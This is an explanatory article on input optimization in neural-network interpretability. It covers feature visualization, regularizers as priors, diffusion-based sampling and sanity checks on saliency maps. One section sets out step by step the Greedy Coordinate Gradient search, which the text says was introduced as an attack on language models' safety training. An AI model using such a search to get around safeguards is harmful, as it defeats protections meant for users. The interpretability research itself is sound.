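# What Optimized Inputs Reveal: Model Mechanisms, Training Data or the Search Method

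## What it means to search for an input, and what can shape the result

Input optimization is a way to study a trained neural network by searching for an input that maximizes a chosen score. The network computes the score, and only the input changes during the search. The score might be the response of one part of an image classifier, in which case the search produces an image, or the probability that a language model gives to some sentence, in which case it produces text. Researchers use the method to visualize what parts of a network respond to, to find faults, and to look for inputs that trigger unwanted behavior.

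The idea comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed a cat a range of images while recording from single cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light at certain positions and angles. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, present input optimization as a similar experiment on an artificial network. One large advantage is that a network is a known mathematical function, so the experimenter can calculate how to improve a stimulus instead of trying image after image. Dumitru Erhan, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues introduced this calculation in 2009 as activation maximization. It is also called feature visualization when the aim is a picture of what some part of a network responds to.

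An optimized image is hard to interpret because several things can shape it. An image full of dog fur may mean that the network detects fur, but its appearance may also come from the photographs the network was trained on, a rule the researcher added to keep the image smooth, or the path the search happened to take.

### Units, gradients and tokens

A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations. Its basic element, the neuron, multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. The result is the neuron's activation. In a convolutional network, a common design for images, neurons at different positions across the image share the same small set of weights and together form a channel. "Unit" can mean a neuron or a channel. Since the weights are fixed after training, a unit's activation depends only on the input.

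Training relies on gradients. Backpropagation computes how fast the network's error would change if each weight changed slightly, and the training program then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. Backpropagation can also compute how fast a unit's activation would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. These rates, taken over all pixels, form the gradient with respect to the input. Input optimization is therefore similar to training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image is adjusted.

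A language model reads tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary, and begins by looking up each token's embedding, a list of numbers, in a table. Searching over text requires a step that searching over images does not, because a token cannot become one percent more like another token the way a pixel can become one percent brighter.

### The objective, and the assumption inside it

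Many searches of this kind follow one formula:

`x* = argmax [s(x) − λR(x)]`

Here s(x) is the score, R(x) is a penalty, or regularizer, that grows as the input becomes less natural or less readable, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used an early version of this method on a classifier trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Their score was the network's raw score for one class, and their penalty was the sum of the squared pixel values. They avoided the final class probability because it can rise when the scores of the other classes fall, even if the chosen class's own score stays the same.

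A second formula describes a whole distribution of inputs:

`q(x) ∝ p(x)·exp(βs(x))`

In this formula, p is the distribution of natural inputs, β is the weight given to the score, and ∝ means "proportional to". At β = 0, q is just p. As β grows, q shifts toward high-scoring inputs. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive q as the distribution that departs least from p, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, among all distributions whose average score reaches a required level. The required level determines β.

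The most probable input under q is the one that maximizes log p(x) + βs(x). Dividing by β gives s(x) + (1/β)·log p(x), which is the first formula with R(x) = −log p(x) and λ = 1/β. A regularizer therefore amounts to an assumption about which inputs are likely, and Zhou and colleagues treat it as a stand-in for the true p. For example, a penalty on squared pixel values corresponds to the assumption that each pixel varies independently around zero in a bell curve, which isn't true of any collection of photographs.

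An invented case with only three possible inputs shows how much this assumption can matter.

| Input | p | s | log p + βs at β = 1 | at β = 2.25 | at β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1 | 0.89 | 2.14 | 3.89 |
| B | 0.09 | 2 | −0.41 | 2.09 | 5.59 |
| C | 0.01 | 3 | −1.61 | 2.14 | 7.39 |

Below β = 2.25, the best input is A, the most common one, and above it the best is C, the rare input with the highest score. B is never the best, because it beats A only when β is above ln 10 (about 2.30) and beats C only when β is below ln 9 (about 2.20). A search for the single best input therefore misses that B can be almost as probable as A and C. At β = 2.25, random draws from q would produce B about 32 percent of the time, and A and C about 34 percent each.

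Suppose that all three inputs have the same score, as they would if the unit did not distinguish between them. The search still returns A, a natural-looking input, at every value of β, but this result reflects only the prior.

### Gradient ascent on an image

For images, the standard search is gradient ascent. The program starts from an image, often random noise, and runs it through the network to get the score. A backward pass then gives the score's gradient with respect to the image. The program adds a small multiple of this gradient to the image, subtracts a small multiple of the penalty's gradient, and repeats.

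For example, a unit might take only two pixels as input, with a score of 3 times the first pixel minus the second. The search maximizes this score minus a penalty of half the sum of the pixels' squares. Starting from (0, 0) with a step size of 0.5, the image moves to (1.5, −0.5), then (2.25, −0.75), then (2.63, −0.88), and settles at (3, −1). These values are exactly the unit's weights, so the optimized image accurately represents the unit here. Without the penalty, the pixel values would grow in magnitude forever. If a second penalty of 0.75 times the squared difference between the pixels is added to discourage neighboring pixels from differing, the search settles at (1.5, 0.5) instead, making the second pixel bright even though the unit responds to its being dark.

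Real networks are far from linear, and their scores have many local peaks, meaning images that no small change can improve. Which peak the search reaches depends on where it starts, how it moves and how the program represents the image. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes searching over an image's spatial frequencies instead of its pixels. The same images remain peaks, but the change stretches some directions and shrinks others, so a search from the same starting image can reach a different peak.

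Without a regularizer, the search usually produces a noisy pattern that strongly excites the unit but that no one can recognize. Olah and colleagues trace part of this noise to the gradient. Some layers of a convolutional network skip positions or merge neighboring ones, and each of these layers adds a checkerboard pattern to the gradient as it passes backward, which then builds up in the image. Researchers have proposed many regularizers to suppress the noise, from blurring to image generators trained on photographs.

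### Searching over tokens

Andy Zou and colleagues introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) in 2023 as an attack on the safety training of language models, but the target doesn't have to be harmful. In *Talking Nonsense* (2024), Cherepanova and Zou used first sentences from Wikipedia articles, news headlines and lines from office emails as targets, as well as toxic text. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) uses the same procedure to search for text that matches a given picture.

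Suppose the target is "The museum opens at nine." The score is the logarithm of the probability that the model continues the prompt with this sentence. In Cherepanova and Zou's set-up, the prompt has 20 tokens, which all start as exclamation marks. Each round of the search then has four steps.

1. The program writes each prompt token as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 at that token's place and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the vector by the embedding table gives the same result as looking the token up, and a multiplication, unlike a look-up, has a gradient. One backward pass yields a number for every vocabulary entry at every position of the prompt.
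2. At each position the program shortlists the 256 tokens whose gradients promise the largest gain in score.
3. It builds 256 candidate prompts, each of which differs from the current prompt in one token drawn at random from the shortlists, and runs them all through the model to get their exact scores.
4. The best candidate becomes the new prompt, and the next round begins. Cherepanova and Zou ran 1,000 rounds.

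The shortlists save work. Llama 2, one of the models in their study, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a 20-token prompt allows about 640,000 single swaps. The shortlists cut these to 5,120, of which the model scores only 256. The gradient therefore only narrows the pool of candidates, and the model's scores determine which one is chosen. As Cherepanova and Zou write it, step 4 also doesn't compare the new prompt with the old one, so a round can lower the score if all its candidates are poor.

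The estimate in step 1 comes from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which used it to find single-character changes that mislead a text classifier. The effect of replacing token a with token b is estimated by subtracting the gradient entry for a from the entry for b. One forward and one backward pass are enough to estimate every possible swap, whereas exact testing would need a forward pass for each. The estimate is approximate because it assumes that the slope of the score at the current token stays constant up to the new token. The points in between correspond to no token, and the true score may curve there.

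Some invented numbers for one position in the museum prompt show what can go wrong:

| Replacement token | Estimated change in score | True change in score |
|---|---|---|
| "open" | +4.0 | −0.5 |
| "museum" | +2.5 | +0.8 |
| "hours" | +0.3 | +3.1 |

As the input moves toward "open", the score rises steeply at first, then falls. As it moves toward "hours", the score is almost flat at first and climbs late. A shortlist of two would contain "open" and "museum", exact testing would pick "museum", and "hours", the best swap, would never be tested. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which describes a search for tokens that make language models malfunction, notes that this kind of approximation is most accurate close to where the gradient was taken, and that GCG applies it to tokens that may be far away.

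Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, measured how well the estimate works in practice on 50 features of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Each feature was a direction in the model's activations that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, had learned to separate out, and the score was the strength of one feature. Among candidates that GCG drew from the top 1,024 tokens by gradient, the swaps that raised the score were spread almost evenly over the ranks, though the largest improvements clustered near the top. When they drew candidates from the model's own predictions instead, many of the helpful swaps had middling or very poor gradient ranks, and those with the worst ranks were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens. The estimate is therefore useful, but a failed GCG run is weak evidence that no good prompt exists.

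### Four things that can shape the result

Researchers usually hope to see the model's computation, the steps by which the trained weights turn an input into a score. In the two-pixel example, the weights 3 and −1 defined this computation.

Data statistics are regularities of the training data that the model has absorbed into its weights. They are part of what the model computes, so they can't be sharply separated from its mechanisms, but the two support different claims. Nguyen and colleagues describe a search for images that would make a captioning network produce the sentence "A bird is sitting on a branch". The search returned branches and trees without any birds. When the researchers erased the bird from a real photograph, the network's caption still mentioned one. They attribute this to the network having learned how often birds and branches occur together. The optimized images correctly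 showed what leads the network to produce the caption, but a reader would be wrong to take them as showing how it represents a bird.

In *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026) take this to an extreme by searching for strong prompts using only a network's own samples. They trained small transformers, the architecture behind most language models, on artificial sequences, each produced by a hidden rule drawn at random. The best possible predictor for such data assigns a probability to each rule and updates it with every symbol, so a prompt acts mainly by shifting those probabilities. The researchers let each trained network generate sequences with no prompt, inferred from them which rules it had learned to expect, and then searched for prompts without running the network again. On one of two tasks, with prompts of six symbols, this clearly beat GCG. Elsewhere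 the comparison was mixed, and on the simpler task GCG did as well or better. For these toy networks, the learned data distribution can be enough to find a strong prompt. The theory fits language models trained on ordinary text only loosely, if at all.

The imposed prior is the researcher's assumption about which inputs are likely. It can take the form of a penalty, a way of representing the image, or a generator that can only produce certain kinds of picture. The smoothness penalty that brightened the second pixel is a simple example. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a powerful prior raises the risk of misleading pictures, because a visual detail may come from the prior, the network or both.

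Optimizer artifacts come from the starting point, the gradient or the search rule. Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG several times from the same starting prompt, so that only its random choices differed. The final activations typically spanned a range equal to 20 percent of the feature's highest activation on ordinary text. The starting prompt also mattered. In 62 percent of comparisons, a prompt that the model itself had written led to a better result than one of random tokens. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues found a larger effect in *Prompts have evil twins* (2023), where they used GCG to look for prompts that reproduce the outputs of an ordinary prompt. On 100 prompts, starting from GPT-4's guess at the prompt gave a closer match than starting from arbitrary tokens 90 percent of the time. GPT-4's guess also contains information about what sensible prompts look like, so a starting point can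 introduce a hidden prior.

The influence of the training distribution is especially hard to isolate because it always enters through the weights and often enters again through the regularizer or the set-up of the search. Simonyan and colleagues started from a blank image and added the average training image to the finished result. Olah and colleagues measured how colors vary together in the training set and built those correlations into their search. Nguyen and colleagues used image generators that had learned to imitate photographs from ImageNet, which was also used to train many of the classifiers under study. If a visualization from such a set-up has lifelike colors, the network may have encoded them, or the researcher may have supplied them from the training photographs.

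### Changing one source at a time

The way to separate the four is the ordinary logic of experiment: change one, hold the others fixed, and compare the results.

| What the researcher changes | What stays fixed | What a different result points to |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights, replaced by random ones | Architecture, regularizer, search | Something learned, whether computation or data statistics |
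| Training data, followed by fresh training | Architecture, regularizer, search | Data statistics, acting through the weights |
| The regularizer or its weight λ | Network, search | Imposed prior |
| Starting point, random choices or search rule | Network, regularizer | Optimizer artifacts |

Nguyen and colleagues trained a classifier on ImageNet photographs with the color channels swapped, then used an image generator to visualize its units. The optimized images also had swapped colors, so in this respect they reflected the network rather than the generator's tendency to produce normal colors.

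In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues applied the same reasoning to saliency maps, which are meant to explain a classification by marking the pixels that mattered to it. They trained a second network on the same images with shuffled labels, so that "dog" no longer went with dogs. Large networks can memorize random labels, so the second network fit its training set without learning anything useful about dogs. If the two networks' maps look alike, the maps cannot be explaining how images relate to labels.

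In these comparisons, a result that survives replacing all the weights does not depend on anything the network learned, but a result that changes may still be a poor guide to what the weights do, even though it depends on them somehow. No row of the table isolates the model's computation, because random weights remove both the learned computation and the data statistics. To isolate the computation, a researcher needs a network whose mechanism is already known, or has to alter one part of the mechanism directly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists several further comparison networks, such as partly trained ones and ones with a single block of weights reset. Each tests something different, so the choice among them should depend on the claim being tested.

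The three-input example also shows that comparing regularizers at a single β can mislead. If the scores stay at 1, 2 and 3 but a new regularizer implies p = 0.75, 0.24 and 0.01, B now wins for every β between about 1.14 and 3.18. At β = 2 the answer changes from A to B although the network is the same, which shows the prior's influence. At β = 5 both regularizers give C, so a researcher who compared them only at that setting might wrongly conclude that the choice of regularizer does not matter.

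## How the regularizer shapes the picture of an image feature

Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert make the best-known argument for optimized images in *Feature Visualization*, a study of GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They argue that optimization separates what causes a unit's response from what merely accompanies the cause. Photographs in the dataset can also excite the unit, but things occur together in photographs, which makes the cause hard to identify. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a unit that responds to a picture of a lawn mower on grass, where the picture cannot show whether the grass matters.

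This argument works best for a search without a regularizer, which changes the image only in ways that raise the score. A regularizer changes it for other reasons. Olah and colleagues place methods on a scale from unregularized search to dataset photographs. Images near the unregularized end avoid misleading correlations but have little to do with the inputs a network receives in use. They look more realistic toward the photograph end, where misleading correlations can return.

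### Where the noise comes from

Strided convolutions, which skip positions, and pooling layers, which merge them, add a checkerboard pattern to the gradient. Olah and colleagues do not claim that these layers explain all the noise in an unregularized image. If the search runs long enough, some of what the unit detects in photographs also appears in the image, but the noise dominates.

A row of pixels shows how skipping causes this. Suppose a filter is three pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time, covering pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 fall under two filter positions, while pixels 2, 4 and 6 fall under one. Backpropagation sums the contributions from every position that covers a pixel, so if all the weights and incoming gradients are equal, pixels 3 and 5 receive twice the gradient of their neighbors. On a two-dimensional image, pixels fall under four, two or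 one filter positions, which makes the checkerboard. Max pooling has a similar effect because it keeps only the largest value in each block and sends the whole gradient back to that value's position.

The counts depend on the layout of the layers, not on anything the network learned. But the noisy image does excite the unit, so it reflects a real property of the network. It is still unclear whether the image is relevant to how the unit responds to photographs.

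### Penalties and random transformations

The most direct remedy is to penalize fine detail. Total variation, a common penalty, adds up the differences between neighboring pixels. Other researchers blur the image slightly after each step, which also amounts to a penalty. Any image is a sum of waves, from coarse to fine, and blurring multiplies each wave's strength by a factor b below 1 that is smaller for finer waves. A gradient step of size η on the penalty ½ca², where a is the wave's strength, multiplies a by 1 − ηc, which is the same as blurring when c = (1 − b)/η. Either way, the researcher assumes that fine detail is unlikely. Sharp edges also contain fine waves, so they fade along with the noise.

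Transformation robustness randomly shifts, rotates or rescales the image before each step, so that the search maximizes the average score over many slightly altered copies. Olah and colleagues shifted images by up to 16 pixels, rotated them by up to 5 degrees and changed their size by up to 5 percent. A one-pixel checkerboard adds little to the average score, because shifting it by one pixel swaps its light and dark squares and turns a gain into a loss. The method assumes that whatever the unit detects survives these changes, so the picture would not show a unit's real response to a pattern one pixel wide.

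### Same peaks, different path

The Fourier parameterization adds no penalty at all. The program writes the image as

`x = F⁻¹(w·z)`

where z holds the numbers that the search adjusts, one per wave, w scales each wave, and F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels. If g is the slope of the score with respect to a wave's strength, the slope with respect to z is wg. A step of size η in z then changes the wave's strength by ηw²g. Since w is never zero, wg is zero exactly where g is zero. Every peak of the score is therefore still a peak, at the same image.

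The scaling does change the direction in which the search moves. Suppose that at the starting image the slope is 1 for a coarse wave and 4 for a fine one. In the ordinary search, the fine wave changes four times as much as the coarse one. With w = 1 for the coarse wave and ¼ for the fine one, the coarse wave changes four times as much as the fine one. If there is one peak in each direction, the two searches can end at different peaks. The scaling therefore alters each peak's basin of attraction, the set of starting points that lead to that peak.

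Olah and colleagues chose the scaling so that all frequencies carry equal energy in z. They could not tell whether it only speeds up the search or also acts as a regularizer. Their images kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, which suggests that the search had not converged. But with every other regularizer off, the scaling still seemed to reduce fine patterns.

The scaling matters more than the switch to waves. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) search over waves instead of pixels for three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. They say the switch suppresses noise and may alter the basins. But their algorithm as printed uses plain gradient ascent without the scaling w, so it takes the same path as a search over pixels from the same starting image. The benefit must therefore come from something else,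 such as the random transformations they also apply.

### A dog's head that turned out to be fur

A score has many peaks, so a single picture can mislead even when it is free of noise. Olah and colleagues give the example of unit 143 in a middle layer of GoogLeNet. A simple search produced what looks like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes and downward-curving edges. Anyone who saw only this picture would probably call the unit a dog-head detector.

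They then searched for several images at once and added a diversity term to make the images differ from one another. For each image, the program takes every pair of channels in a layer, multiplies their responses position by position and adds up the products. The resulting table, called a Gram matrix, records which patterns occur together, regardless of where they are. The diversity term falls as the tables of two images become more similar. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had edges that curve upward, but they all still had a furry texture. Dataset photographs broadly confirmed that the unit responds to this texture, and one that activated it showed a spoon whose color and texture resembled dog fur.

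The spoon is the best evidence here because it comes from outside the search. The diversity term is also a regularizer, and Olah and colleagues warn that it can make unrelated details appear, such as eyes. An eye in one of the varied images is therefore weak evidence about what the unit detects. An image without an eye is more informative, provided that it excites the unit about as strongly as the others do. Varied images also helped show that a unit in a later layer responds to cats, foxes and cars, a range that no single picture could have represented fairly.

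### When a second network draws the picture

Learned priors give the most realistic images. In a 2016 method by Nguyen and colleagues, a generator network turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture, and the search adjusts the list instead of the pixels. The generator had learned to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the activity in one layer of CaffeNet, the classifier they mainly studied.

The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues compares such pictures with those from six other priors for the same output units. For the bell pepper unit, several of the simpler priors gave fragments of pepper scattered over the image, and the generator gave a more coherent whole. Although the unit and its weights are the same in both cases, the fragments suggest that the network has learned only local cues such as shiny green skin, while the whole pepper suggests that it has learned the object's shape.

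In the 2016 study, the researchers kept the generator fixed and changed the network to find out which source the shape came from. They trained classifiers on 1,000 classes of ordinary photographs and 1,000 classes of altered ones. For one classifier, they altered the photographs by cutting each into quarters and rearranging the quarters at random, and for another, by blurring them. Images optimized for the units of the cut-up classes showed cut-up objects, and those for the blurred classes looked washed out, although the generator had been trained on normal photographs.

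The generator therefore does not produce whole objects for a unit that learned fragments. The test is less informative about details that don't affect a unit's activation, because the generator fills those in with whatever is common in photographs. For example, Nguyen and colleagues argue that grass in an optimized image of a lawn mower is a sign that the unit has learned to respond to grass. But a generator that learned from mowers on lawns could add grass even if the unit doesn't respond to it. Erasing the grass and measuring the activation again would test this more directly.

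The generator also produced worse images for networks whose architecture was less like CaffeNet's. A poor picture of a unit in one of these networks may therefore reflect a mismatch between the generator and the network, although Nguyen and colleagues note that the networks' greater depth might also explain the lower quality.

### Fixing the spectrum

In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) wanted to make readable pictures of features in modern networks without a generator. They first examined why the Fourier method fails on these networks. Its images for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, had far more energy in high frequencies than ImageNet photographs do. They did not see this excess in images for older networks such as VGG.

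Their method, MACO, uses the fact that each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. MACO fixes every magnitude at the average for ImageNet photographs and searches only over the phases:

`x = F⁻¹(r·exp(iφ))`, with r fixed and φ free

MACO optimizes only an image's phase because, in experiments, people recognized objects mainly by phase. It needs no penalty weight and uses only two random transformations, cropping and added noise. Fel and colleagues tested 500 optimized images on classifiers not used in the search. For images made from a ResNet, VGG16 assigned the intended class to 90 percent of the MACO images and 20 percent of the Fourier ones. For images made from a vision transformer, the figures were 50 and 30 percent.

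Fixing r assumes much less than using a generator, because r contains no objects. But r still comes from photographs and is the same for every unit. For example, an image filled with evenly spaced stripes has nearly all its energy in a few waves, so MACO cannot produce it, even for a unit that responds to nothing else. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a picture may have to depart from the natural spectrum to be informative, particularly to expose a spurious feature. When they removed the crops and the noise, the average class score rose from about 5 to 11.7, while the images moved further from real photographs. Two of their three measures assess closeness to ImageNet photographs, so scores on them partly reflect the constraint itself.

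### Drawing samples instead of finding a peak

Zhou and colleagues object to looking for a single best image at all, because in high dimensions the most probable point can be very different from a typical one. For example, if an image is pure noise, with pixel values that vary independently around mid-gray, the most probable image is uniformly gray, yet in practice no draw looks like it. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and if each has a standard deviation of 1, a typical draw lies about 388 units from uniform gray. A regularized search can similarly end at an image that excites the unit strongly but is unlike the network's usual inputs. That image also reflects the regularizer's biases, such as excessive smoothness.

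Retrieving the top photographs from a dataset has other biases, which the three-input example illustrates. The inputs A, B and C have probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and scores 1, 2 and 3. A cutoff at 1.5 keeps B and C, and 90 percent of what it keeps is B, which only just passes. Zhou and colleagues call this boundary bias. Another problem is threshold instability. If the cutoff moves from 1.9 to 2.1, B is dropped and the feature seems to mean something else.

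The cutoff at 1.5 gives an average score of 2.1. The distribution q from the previous section, which reweights inputs by score instead of excluding any, has the same average, with 29 percent A, 32 percent B and 39 percent C. It is also closer to the natural distribution, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 1.51, compared with 2.30 for the cutoff.

Their sampler, EnergyDPS, is meant to draw images from q. It uses a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. At each step, the model estimates what the finished image will look like. EnergyDPS computes the feature's activation on this estimate and uses the gradient to nudge the unfinished image toward a higher activation. Each run gives a different sample.

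The researchers tested the sampler on DINOv3, a vision model from Meta, using features that a variant of a sparse autoencoder had found in a middle layer. They compared it with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which searches for a text prompt that makes an image generator produce pictures that activate the feature. They tuned all three methods to reach similar activations on 100 randomly chosen features.

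| Measure | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 16.51 | 15.34 | 16.20 |
| QualiCLIP, an automatic image-quality score | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| NRQM, another such score | 4.49 | 6.75 | 6.78 |
| Clarity of the shared concept, human raters, scale 1–4 | 1.92 | 1.95 | 2.92 |

Four people rated the pictures for clarity without knowing which method had made each one. Two language models rated the same sets and also ranked EnergyDPS first. The activations were similar, so the clearer pictures lost little faithfulness in that narrow sense. But the features have no known correct labels, so a rater could find a concept clear and still be wrong about the feature. A diffusion model is also a strong learned prior, which raises the same difficulty as the generator of 2016. Zhou and colleagues accept that this prior may favor natural-looking images and miss unnatural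 evidence that matters to the model being studied.

### One feature, several pictures

Zhou and colleagues also showed that very different images can activate the same feature about equally strongly. They sampled images for one feature while also rewarding agreement with a fixed text prompt, as measured by CLIP, a model that scores how well images match text. Across four images, the CLIP score rose from 4.2 to 40.8 and the content changed markedly, while the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. All four images strongly activate the feature, but the prompt determined much of what they show.

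In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) used four methods to visualize the same ImageNet classes. The Fourier method and MACO produced repetitive patterns on both a ResNet and a vision transformer. DeepInversion, which they could not apply to the transformer, produced less repetitive images but added irrelevant backgrounds to a candle and blue and yellow patches to a dog. Their own method, also called VITAL, produced the cleanest images.

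Instead of maximizing the unit's activation, VITAL searches for an image that produces the same distribution of channel responses in several layers as a set of real reference images. The references for a class are random photographs of that class, and those for an internal unit are the image patches that excite it most. Matching the distribution discourages endless repetition, but it also brings back the problem of the lawn mower, since grass in the references would affect the target. Görgün and colleagues therefore weight each response by its estimated relevance to the unit. How well the method separates what excites the unit from what merely appears alongside it then depends on this estimate, which comes from another explanation method.

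In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) varied the regularizers used to picture sparse autoencoder feature 14 in a diffusion model. Weak settings produced a muddy texture like a crowd. Stronger random transformations and a penalty that kept the mean and spread of the image's internal code near normal values produced cables. The feature's dataset examples also contained cable-like structures, which supports the second picture. Szokalski and Modrzejewski suggest that the regularizers helped the search escape a poor local maximum.

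The best settings also depended on the kind of unit. Single channels benefited from smoothing, while sparse autoencoder features did better without it. Both needed a starting picture, because every search the researchers tested without one ended in noise. They made the starting pictures by strengthening the unit inside the model as it generated an image. These pictures could also mislead. One channel's picture seemed to contain a house, but the same pattern appeared for unrelated channels that used the same random seed.

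### Methods chosen by eye

Szokalski and Modrzejewski changed a setting when the new pictures looked better to them. Nguyen and colleagues did much the same in 2016, trying random combinations of settings and keeping those that gave the best images. They found no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognizable its picture was.

An essay from the project Explainable Intelligent Systems, also titled *Feature Visualization*, bases an objection on this practice. The search adjusts pixels to raise a score, but researchers also adjust the search and keep the changes that make its pictures easier to understand. The essay compares this to trying many statistical analyses and reporting the one that reaches significance. Such work is legitimate exploration, but it cannot test whether networks learn features that people can understand, because the researchers selected for understandable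 pictures. The essay adds that no one has conclusively shown that the fine patterns researchers work to remove play no part in how networks classify real images.

The best reply is that the researcher's taste cannot explain differences between units, because a method's settings apply to many units at once. If the same settings give fur for one unit and balls for another, the difference must come from the units or from chance in the search, and repeated runs can rule out chance. A picture also suggests predictions that can fail. If unit 143 responds to fur, as its picture suggests, then furry-looking things other than dogs should excite it, and the spoon did. The cut-up classes are stronger evidence, because the researchers had tuned the generator method to give attractive pictures, yet it gave broken objects for classes whose training images were cut up. A later section describes further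 tests, which measure whether people can use the pictures to predict a unit's responses.

This reply defends claims about individual units, but it does not support the general claim that a network is made of parts people can understand, because researchers are most likely to treat units with unreadable pictures as failures of the method. The essay argues that a readable picture shows the facet of a unit's behavior that is easiest to understand, and that the unit may have others.

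## Testing explanations on networks with random weights

When researchers have chosen a method's settings by eye, they can check the method by running it on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. If the pictures are as convincing as those from a trained network, their appeal cannot be evidence about what training produced. Researchers first developed this test for saliency maps, and most of what they know about its weaknesses also comes from work on those maps.

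A saliency map explains a network's response to one image. The simplest kind is the gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels, shown as a picture that is brightest where a small change would affect the score most. Input optimization uses the same gradient but follows it for many steps, usually from noise, to make a new image that describes a unit in general. A saliency map starts from an existing photograph, so parts of the photograph can appear in the map regardless of what the network does.

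### Randomizing weights and labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps from Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and from smaller networks trained on handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. They replaced the trained weights with random ones in stages, working down from the output layer, and recomputed every map after each stage. Inception took 17 stages. In a separate test, they randomized one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in the others.

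They compared the maps before and after by the rank correlation between pixels, with and without the signs of the values. They also used structural similarity (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch, and a measure that compares the directions of edges. Unrelated random maps scored close to zero on nearly all of these measures.

| Method | How it makes the map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the class score at each pixel | Passed |
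| GradCAM | Sum of the last convolutional layer's channels, weighted by their average gradients | Passed |
| Gradient × input | Each slope times the pixel's value | Mixed |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients summed over scaled versions of the image, times the image | Mixed |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient with negative values set to zero on the way back | Failed |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM times guided backpropagation | Failed |

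For the two mixed methods, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomization, and the rank correlation stayed high when the researchers ignored signs. When they included signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. The outline survives because both methods multiply by the image. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied an image by random numbers instead of a gradient, the image's structure still dominated the product.

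In the test with shuffled labels, the gradient and GradCAM maps changed substantially, but guided backpropagation still marked most of a digit as relevant. For a network trained to estimate children's bone age, the guided backpropagation map of an X-ray was virtually indistinguishable from the map for the same architecture with completely random weights.

### How guided backpropagation redraws the image

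*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) explains why this happens. It starts with a small random network made up of one convolutional layer, a ReLU (a function that turns negative numbers into zero) and a layer of output weights.

At each patch of the image, the ReLU zeroes the output of every filter whose dot product with the patch is negative. The remaining filters all have a positive component in the patch's direction, so their average points that way and their other components cancel. The plain gradient multiplies each of these filters by its output weight, which is as likely to be negative as positive, so the sum is noise. Guided backpropagation drops the filters with negative output weights, so the sum of the rest reproduces the patch.

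Suppose that a patch has two pixels with values (1, 0), that the filters are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and that the network has two copies of each filter, one with output weight +1 and one with −1. Only the copies of (1, 1) and (1, −1) respond. Their contributions to the plain gradient cancel to (0, 0), while guided backpropagation gives (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), which is the patch at double brightness. In a real random network, the cancellation is imperfect, so the plain gradient contains noise.

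The averaging needs fewer filters when each one covers fewer pixels, so it is especially likely in convolutional networks, whose filters are small. Nie and colleagues got a readable picture of a cat from a random convolutional network with 256 filters, but only noise from a random network in which each of 4,096 neurons took the whole image as input. On a smaller version of the picture, even 70,000 such neurons gave a worse result than 64 convolutional filters.

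In a trained network, the recovery is partial because the convolutional layers block some patches, such as those without edges. The map therefore looks like a cleaned-up copy of the photograph. The weights affect the map, but in nearly the same way for every class. When the researchers altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a kind of fur hat, the gradient map changed markedly, but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed.

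### Objections to the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the test's result depends on the task. A picture of a digit contains nothing else, so a trained network should respond to the digit, and a random one may well do so too. In that case, similar maps are correct for both networks and don't reveal a fault in the saliency method.

They therefore built tasks in which the correct map differs from a random network's map. In one, each image joined two ImageNet photographs, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only the photograph from one group of classes determined the label. After training, both the gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso and ignored the baboon, whereas a random network's maps highlighted both. This fits the account by Nie and colleagues, since training could have taught the convolutional layers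 to block baboons. But the baboon was irrelevant to every label, so the experiment doesn't show that guided backpropagation can distinguish the evidence for one class from the evidence for another, the ability on which it had done worst.

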